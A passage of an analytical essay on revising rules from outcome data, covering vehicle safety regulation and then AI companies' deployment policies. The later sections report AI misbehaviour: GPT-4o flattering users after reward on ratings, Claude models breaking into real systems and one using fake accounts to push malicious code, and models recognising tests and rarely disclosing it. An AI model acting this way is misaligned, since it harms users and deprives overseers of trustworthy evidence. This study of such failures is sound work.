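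Erickson's point about evaluation is sound for costs and energy use, which a city can measure within six years. It is much weaker for hurricanes and earthquakes, because six years may pass without one. Connecticut has ordered a report on the effects of its pause by 1 January 2029, according to Building Design+Construction's *Connecticut joins possible trend of longer building code cycles* (2026). By then, builders will have worked for perhaps a year or two under rules that differ from those the state would otherwise have adopted. The report can estimate what they saved, but it will probably have no storm damage to compare with the savings.

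## Vehicle safety rules: the third brake light and automated driving

Cars crash every day, whereas engineers have to wait for a storm to test a building code. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, required a third brake light on new cars from 1985. It had plenty of data on the light, since police in eight states with about a quarter of the US population recorded some 300,000 cars a year struck from behind. Even so, NHTSA took until 1998 to work out how much the light helped. The agency now also collects crash reports on automated driving, where a company can change the software of a whole fleet within weeks.

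### The third brake light

The third brake light sits on a car's centre line, usually higher than the other two, and is meant to help the driver behind notice braking sooner. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) traces its record from the first trials. Washington taxis with the light had 36% fewer rear impacts per million miles than similar taxis without it. Telephone company cars in four regions had 35% fewer, and New York taxis 34% fewer. In October 1983 NHTSA required the light on cars built from September 1985 and forecast a 33% reduction. At the same time, it published a plan for measuring the actual effect.

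NHTSA's first evaluation used crashes from the summer of 1986. The second, Kahane's *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data* (1989), used a full year of crashes from 11 states. The 1998 evaluation covered ten years.

| Evidence | Crashes from | Fall in rear impacts | Confidence bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fleet trials | before the rule | 34–36% | |
| First evaluation | summer 1986 | 15% | about 7–22% |
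| 1989 evaluation | 1987 | 11.3% | 8.8–13.8% |
| 1998 evaluation | 1986 | 5.1% | 2.5–7.7% |
| 1998 evaluation | 1987 | 8.5% | 6.1–10.9% |
| 1998 evaluation | 1988 | 7.2% | 4.8–9.5% |
| 1998 evaluation | 1989–95 | 4.3% | 2.9–5.8% |

Police files don't record how far each car has driven, so Kahane and Hertz used other crashes as a stand-in for mileage. A third brake light should not affect how often a car hits a tree or runs into someone else. In Florida in 1987, cars from model year 1985 had 6,773 rear impacts and 22,959 other crashes. Cars from model year 1986, the first with the light, had 25,989 other crashes. At the same ratio, they would have had about 7,667 rear impacts. They had 7,161, or 7% fewer.

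Comparing the 1986 cars with 1980 models would have made the light seem to increase rear impacts by 20%. As cars age, rear impacts make up a smaller share of their crashes, perhaps because the cars pass to younger and more aggressive drivers. The 1989 evaluation corrected for this but assumed that the share falls steadily, though it hardly changes in the first three years. The correction was therefore too strong for nearly new cars, which helps explain why the estimate for 1987 later dropped from 11.3% to 8.5%. To check the new method, Kahane and Hertz applied it to pairs of model years with the same lights. It gave an average "effect" of about a quarter of one percent, in the wrong direction.

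Part of the fall from 35% to 4% is therefore a correction of earlier estimates. The trials also used crashes reported by participants, while the evaluations used crashes reported by police. But the 1998 series used the same method throughout, and it still shows the benefit halving between 1987 and 1989 and then levelling off.

The likely reason is that drivers grew used to the light. Almost nobody who followed a test taxi in the 1970s had seen one before, and by 1995 most cars had it. The low estimate for 1986, when the light was newest, fits this explanation badly, though its bounds are wide. The results for light trucks fit it better. NHTSA required the light on them from September 1993, when drivers already knew it from cars. Rear impacts fell by about 5%, and the effect was no larger in the early years. The bounds on that figure run from 0.3% to 9.4%, so it is only weak support for the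 explanation.

A regulator who stopped measuring after the first summer would have kept the 15% figure, which was based on 1,571 struck cars with the light. At that rate, the light would prevent roughly 320,000 to 480,000 police-reported crashes a year once every vehicle had one. At the long-term rate, it would prevent 92,000 to 137,000.

The decision to keep the rule would have been the same. The lights cost buyers about $206 million a year in 1994 dollars and prevent $655 million in property damage, so a 1.4% reduction would cover their cost. But if each light had cost $50 instead of $13.60, the yearly total would have been about $760 million. A 15% reduction would have prevented three times that much property damage, while a 4.3% reduction would have prevented less than the lights cost.

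*Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996), an independent study of insurance claims, found 5% fewer rear-end collisions from 1986 to 1991, which was early evidence of the decline that NHTSA later confirmed. By then NHTSA had extended the rule to light trucks, based on the light's early success on cars and on tests in which volunteers braked 0.09 seconds sooner behind a simulated truck that had it. The long-term figure for cars came out twelve and a half years after the rule took effect.

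The evaluation was possible partly because nearly every car model gained a third brake light in the same model year. NHTSA later studied whether LED brake lights prevent crashes. All 17 models in that study had switched to LEDs when the manufacturer redesigned the car or rearranged its rear lights, and the agency concluded that the crash data probably wouldn't support a firm answer.

### Who must report an automated crash

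Automated driving has the most developed outcome reporting of any AI deployment. In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets in certain cities. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed, but a person must supervise it.

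The order applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Reporting is mandatory, which avoids much of the bias in voluntary reports about drugs. A crash falls under the order if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so companies must still report a crash when the system hands control back to the driver at the last moment.

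Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers any crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Operators of these systems must report lesser crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if their vehicle was the striking vehicle. The reporting period starts when a company hears of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has confirmed the facts.

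NHTSA introduced the $1,000 threshold when it amended the order in April 2025. If another driver now bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes $800 of damage, nobody has to report it. The agency also abolished a one-day deadline for some reports, stopped requiring companies to file in months without a crash, and in most cases stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. It estimates that these changes cut the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Anyone who plots crash reports across 2025 therefore has to allow for a break in the series, as Campbell did with the Chicago theft figures.

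The crash reporting requirements did not change in 2026. In May, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of reporting on the same terms. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reports that the agency had promised to propose a permanent rule by November 2025. In May 2026 the agency was still planning that rule.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details and whatever companies claim as confidential business information. In the order, NHTSA limits what companies may claim and warns that it will publish most facts about a crash. It can't share the removed information, even with state governments. Several commenters, including the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas, raised concerns about access to the reports or how they are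 checked. The agency declined to require independent verification because it would delay the reports, and says it compares them with police records, news coverage and complaints. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies misreported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still correcting the records.

NHTSA also declined to ask for mileage. It says the order is meant to give early warning, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation.

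### Miles and a fair human benchmark

Crash counts, like counts of drug reports, can mislead unless they are adjusted for exposure, which here means miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that automated vehicle incidents in a public database rose slightly over time while incidents per mile fell, although neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

The same paper shows how a careless comparison with human drivers can mislead. The rate calculated from the database is 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the database includes near-misses and software faults that police would not record, and it covers several jurisdictions, while the mileage comes only from California.

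Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its mileage voluntarily and has the most detailed comparison. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It takes its crash data from the reports it files under the order and lists the report numbers so that outsiders can repeat the analysis.

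The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage in the same cities. Waymo makes three main adjustments to it:

- **Roads.** The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. This matters a great deal, because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.
- **Severity.** The main figures cover only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. Companies report far smaller bumps than the police do. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mile per hour.
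- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, for lack of a good estimate.

Waymo's vehicles were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. If the human benchmark is exact, chance variation in the count of 182 gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction. The reduction in crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95%, but there were only three such crashes against 58 expected, and the same calculation gives an interval of 85% to 99%.

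The reduction varies widely by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. Front-to-rear crashes fell the least, and a robotaxi can do little to keep another driver from hitting it from behind.

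It is safe to conclude that Waymo's vehicles have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of street, though the exact percentage is less certain. Waymo wrote the comparison and chose the benchmark, and the correction for unreported crashes works in its favour. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. To erase the difference, Waymo would have had to hide more than 800 injury crashes from a regulator that also reads police reports and the news.

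Insurance claims, which don't depend on the police, also support this conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general over 25.3 million miles. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that reports under the order, much as Kahane and Hertz did with brake lights. Its results agree with Waymo's on which crashes fall most, but the mix of crash types doesn't measure how often a company's vehicles crash overall.

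The benefit shows no sign yet of fading. An earlier Waymo study found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to today's figure, although the cities and the benchmark method have changed since.

The comparison covers only surface streets, and Waymo's vehicles have since had problems on freeways. It excludes crashes that a Waymo vehicle may have contributed to without being touched, because police data don't count such vehicles either. It also omits dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

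### From a school bus to a software update

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's vehicles used to do so, until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some vehicles that had stopped for a bus then concluded that they were in its way and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what followed:

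- **Mid-September 2025.** The new software reaches most of the fleet.
- **22 September.** Waymo's own monitoring records the first known case.
- **October.** Engineers investigate a rise in such cases, find the cause and write a fix.
- **30 October.** A company safety committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule.
- **5–17 November.** All 3,067 affected vehicles receive it.
- **10 December.** Waymo files the recall.

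The whole fleet had new software 56 days after the first case. The recall came 23 days later and was a legal record of a change that Waymo had already made. Waymo owns the vehicles, so it had no owners to notify and no garage visits to arrange. The update also reached every existing vehicle, as a new building code or brake-light rule does not. (Shops sold retrofit brake lights, but only about a tenth of older cars had one by mid-1987.)

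Fixes are not always fast. In an earlier case, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* shows that the agency began investigating collisions with gates and chains in May 2024, and that Waymo's corrected software dates from that November.

The Standing General Order did not help detect the school bus problem, because no vehicle hit anything. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation on 17 October, cites media reports as the reason. Video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo vehicle passing a stopped school bus. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo in writing whether it would stop driving at school times and file a recall. Waymo declined to suspend service, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software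 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

They did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle in Austin was the first to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal crash investigator. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The November update may have removed the original fault without preventing this violation, which came from a person's mistake.

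On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The timing alone does not show that the remedy was inadequate. If the agency counted incidents until it opened the query, roughly four times as many school weeks came after the fix as between the faulty release and the fix, so most incidents would fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by 70%. Judging the remedy requires the number of incidents and the number of buses Waymo's vehicles met, and the agency's notice gives neither. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to the website Bot Mutiny (2026). Even so, the update was supposed to stop these incidents, so any later incident with the original cause would show that it failed.

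Waymo has had a similar repeat recall over freeway driving. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a June 2026 recall, made after some vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, again for entering closed freeway lanes, and filed a second recall because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers 2026). Days earlier California had barred its robotaxis from state freeways. Waymo was still working on a remedy to keep vehicles out of closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

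Changing a federal standard takes far longer than any of this. Researchers began testing the third brake light in 1974, NHTSA issued the rule in 1983, and the first cars had to comply in 1985. Extending it to light trucks took five years from the reaction tests to the compliance date. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a standard binds every manufacturer, and the agency must propose it, take comments and allow time to retool. A recall fixes one company's fault but doesn't stop its competitors from making the same mistake. Fast updates can also spread faults. The update that made Waymo's vehicles pass school buses spread through the fleet as easily as the one meant to correct the problem.

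### Have crash data changed a general rule?

Crash reports have led to investigations. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation within the month. A report filed under the order prompted it, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency says the order has also informed numerous investigations of driver assistance.

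The changes that NHTSA has made or proposed to federal standards for automated vehicles mostly remove requirements that assume a human driver. In 2022 it amended 13 standards to suit new vehicle designs, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. In March 2026 it proposed that vehicles without manual controls need not display which gear they are in, on the grounds that this would remove an unnecessary burden (NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026)). In September it asked for comments on interim guidance for exempting automated vehicles from standards so that companies can deploy them commercially (NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026)). None of these changes is based on crash data or limits how often an automated vehicle may crash.

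Crash reports have clearly changed one rule, the reporting order itself. In 2025 NHTSA narrowed it to the kinds of crash that had proved most useful to its investigators. A limit on crash rates would require mileage data from every company, which the agency has decided not to collect routinely.

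## How AI companies revise their own deployment rules

Chatbot developers write most of their own deployment standards. They choose the tests a model must pass before launch and decide which findings call for extra safeguards. Because they hold records of millions of conversations a day, they could in principle revise those standards faster than any regulator. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began withdrawing a faulty update four days after the release began, while Waymo took 56 days to replace the software that had led its vehicles past stopped school buses. OpenAI also revised its deployment standards twice in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a rule that can take effect because of a forecast, before there are any results to measure.

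### The update that flattered its users

An update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, led the model to flatter people, agree with their doubts, feed their anger and encourage them to act on impulse, a pattern AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company built the update and why it released it.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving the model's memory of its users and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

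Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the new model, which used fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some of the staff who spend long periods talking to each new model thought it felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style than flattery, which OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the test results despite these concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

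In an A/B test, a company can assign users to the two versions at random, which removes confounding. Neither the Sentencing Commission nor Florida's engineers could do this. OpenAI's result was probably accurate, in that users did prefer the new model. But the training had just rewarded the model for pleasing users, so a test of whether it pleased users was unlikely to reveal its sycophancy, which is almost exactly the problem Goodhart warned about. A larger test or a better comparison group would not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring the wrong outcome and had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

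OpenAI did have a written standard. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section on sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The rule was sound, but OpenAI released the model without checking whether the model followed it.

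OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week with a single default personality, so even a few days of faulty behavior could reach many people.

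User feedback had supported the launch, but within days it was negative. OpenAI does not explain the change. Users may give a thumbs-up to one pleasant answer and notice only after a weekend of use that the model praises everything.

On 2 May, eight days after the release began, OpenAI announced new release rules. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company had used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Under the new rules, invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems can each block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

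Eight days is a far shorter lag than any in sentencing, drug labelling, building codes or federal vehicle standards, but a public failure forced the revision, so it resembles what McCray and colleagues call "reality bites back" more than planned adaptation. The revision also depends heavily on one case. Testers were right to be uneasy about this update, but the company's account does not include how often testers were uneasy about models that then caused no trouble. If that happens often, the new rule will delay many harmless releases. The account also has no estimate of harm. OpenAI withdrew the model because of what it wrote to people, without data on what those people then did.

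### Counting conversations about suicide and psychosis

OpenAI wrote in the same account that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year before, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. In September 2025 it announced 120 days of changes. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company had begun to send some conversations showing acute distress to models that reason longer before answering. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records that on 3 October the company updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress.

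Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such conversations were and how much the update had improved the answers. The last three columns below show the fall in answers that did not meet OpenAI's guidelines or that clinicians judged undesirable. I calculated the hard-test column from OpenAI's published pass rates.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor answers, real use | Fall, hard tests | Fall, rated by clinicians |
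|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 94% | 42% |

According to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025), ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is over 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is about 560,000. The groups overlap because one person can show several of these signs. The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs, while the figure for users counts only explicit ones.

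To produce the shares, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, checked them with outside clinicians, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. Its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when real cases are rare, the false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose that 0.1% of users are truly at risk, and that the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The measured share would be 0.18%, and more than half of the people flagged would not be at risk. Halving the false alarms would lower the measured share to 0.13%, a fall of 28%, even though nobody's state of mind had changed. OpenAI doesn't give the system's error rates in its post, but it warns that small differences in method can change the figures considerably and that later measurements may not be comparable with these.

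Even a perfectly accurate share would not measure harm that the chatbot caused. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. If each of them mentioned those thoughts to a chatbot in just one week of that year, about 0.1% of adults would do so in an average week, close to OpenAI's 0.15%, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The comparison is crude, since OpenAI's users live all over the world and its category is narrower than serious thoughts of suicide. But it shows that the figure is compatible with a chatbot that harms people, helps them or does neither.

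The share could also rise when ChatGPT improves, because more people might confide in a better listener. It could fall if ChatGPT got worse, for example by answering every sad remark with a helpline number, because people might stop mentioning suicide. Diagnoses of depression fell in a similar way after the FDA's warning, without any sign that fewer young people were depressed.

The figures on answer quality are more useful for revising a standard, because they measure something OpenAI controls. They also vary with the method, and three ways of measuring one update gave improvements ranging from 39% to 94%. Part of the spread comes from the baseline, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two methods compared it with the August version of GPT-5. Part comes from the cases. OpenAI chose the hard tests because they tended to elicit bad answers, and for psychosis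 and emotional reliance the gain was larger on these tests than in real use. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, which limits the precision of all these numbers.

All three columns measure whether answers matched what OpenAI and its advisers consider good practice, not whether people who received better answers were safer a month later. A company could come closer to measuring that by randomly assigning people to the old or new version and comparing what happened to them, but most of the outcomes that matter occur after people close the app.

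OpenAI amended its standard by adding emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the baseline safety tests for future models. Companies decide what to publish about such measurements, except for incidents that some laws now require them to report.

### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds at which the company has to do more to control a particular risk. One of them concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as AI assistance doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress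 rather than on what it had observed from current models. In the system card (a report on a model's tests) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgment uncertain.

Anthropic forecast what future models will be able to do, and the forecast brought into force requirements that the company had written in advance. This is not an outcome-feedback loop, because the forecast did not measure the effect of any safeguard. Even an observed doubling would have measured only a source of danger. Anthropic could pass every threshold in its policy and adopt every required safeguard without learning whether any of them worked. If it took precautions early and no disaster followed, it would struggle to tell whether the precautions had prevented one or the forecast had been wrong. Hospitals face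 the same ambiguity when they treat patients they expect to return and those patients do not come back.

There is still a good case for such a rule, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose that capability on some measure doubles every four months and that a safeguard takes six months to build. A company that starts work when it observes the threshold will have the safeguard ready when its models are about 2.8 times as capable as the threshold level. If AI assistance shortens the doubling time to two months, they will be eight times as capable. This threshold therefore concerns the same change that makes waiting for evidence riskier. Some of the harms might also be irreversible, which would leave no chance to revise the rule and try again. Regulators act on forecasts too. NHTSA required the third brake light because it expected a 33% fall in rear impacts, and few people would say it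 should have waited for ten years of crashes first.

But NHTSA published the rule with a plan for measuring the light's effect, and the measurements eventually showed a long-term benefit of about 4%. A forecast should likewise be specific enough to be proved wrong, and outsiders should be able to see the evidence behind it.

On that second point, Anthropic's practice is mixed. It invited METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment for the work, to study whether AI was speeding up its research. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal data and METR interviewed employees (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast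 as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore have few ways to check METR's conclusions.

METR's estimate is close to the doubling in the threshold, though it covers only one kind of task and attributes most, not all, of the gain to AI. This leaves little difference between expecting the threshold to be met and observing that it has been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR's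 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, objects to relying on such judgments at all. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it makes little sense to talk of auditing companies' safety claims when there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. I think this criticism of the evidence is right, but it doesn't defeat the case for a forecast trigger. If nobody can measure the danger well, waiting for a confident measurement means acting late. The lack of good measurements does mean that a company's forecast deserves little trust when the company uses it to justify doing less.

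Anthropic also revises its practices after things go wrong. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be in a closed simulation, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and they had access to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to lapses in security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also described the changes the company had made. This is a feedback loop, although the incidents happened during testing, not customer use.

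### Low risk for the wrong reason

Every few months Anthropic publishes a report on how dangerous it considers its models. Its August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models also scored so close to the maximum on the company's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer tell them apart. Anthropic also disclosed in its report that a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests, went unnoticed for eleven months.

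In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

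The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto its publication, though it asked for no redactions. These limits made the review less thorough, but they can hardly explain why the reviewers were critical.

The reason for the low rating matters more for rule-making than the rating itself. If models cause no catastrophe because they are not capable enough, a clean record is no evidence that the safeguards work. Similarly, ten years without a hurricane don't show whether a building code would keep roofs on. But unlike hurricanes, models become more capable every few months, so a company that relaxed its safeguards because nothing had gone wrong would be doing so just as they became necessary.

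### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently under test because its input may contain clues that it is being tested, whereas a roof fails at the same wind speed whether or not engineers are studying it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The probes succeeded, and they also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests look artificial to the model.

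The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

That figure leaves few cases in which the model might have behaved as it would outside a test. If evaluators run 1,000 scenarios and see no bad behaviour, they can usually conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If the model identified 960 of those scenarios as possible tests, only 40 remain, and seeing no bad behaviour in 40 scenarios is compatible with a rate as high as 7%. Those 40 are also not a random sample, because they are the ones that looked least like tests to the model.

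A model may suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for barely estimating the direction or size of the change in those choices. To estimate it, evaluators would need to compare the model's behaviour in pairs of scenarios that differ only in the clues to a test.

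It is uncertain whether models behave better or worse when they think they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, worries that a model could appear harmless under evaluation and act differently once released. But a model may also behave worse when it believes no real people are at stake. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the company's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and Claude broke into real systems.

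Evaluation awareness has already made one comparison between models hard to interpret. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the internet deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when researchers investigated, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. The cause may be better training, or the newer models may have noticed the test. In the latter case, a standard that accepts the improved score as proof of safety will reward models for recognising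 tests.

Models don't reliably disclose when they recognize a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on these disclosures would have thought that evaluation awareness was falling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

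All this makes evidence from real use more valuable. Real conversations affect people, and a developer can check its test results against them. If a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 test conversations but one in 100 comparable real ones, the developer learns that its tests understate the rate of misbehavior by a factor of ten.

Evidence from real use also has limits. A model that often suspects it is being tested may mistake some real requests for tests, so it may behave well in use partly because it wrongly believes somebody is checking. If companies build more realistic tests from real conversations, models will have more trouble telling tests from real use. That would improve the tests, but it could also lead a model to treat more real users as fictional. Developers get evidence from use only by releasing the model, so the data on a fault come from the first people to encounter it.

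Someone also has to find the misbehaviour in the records, and developers commonly do this by having one AI model read another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

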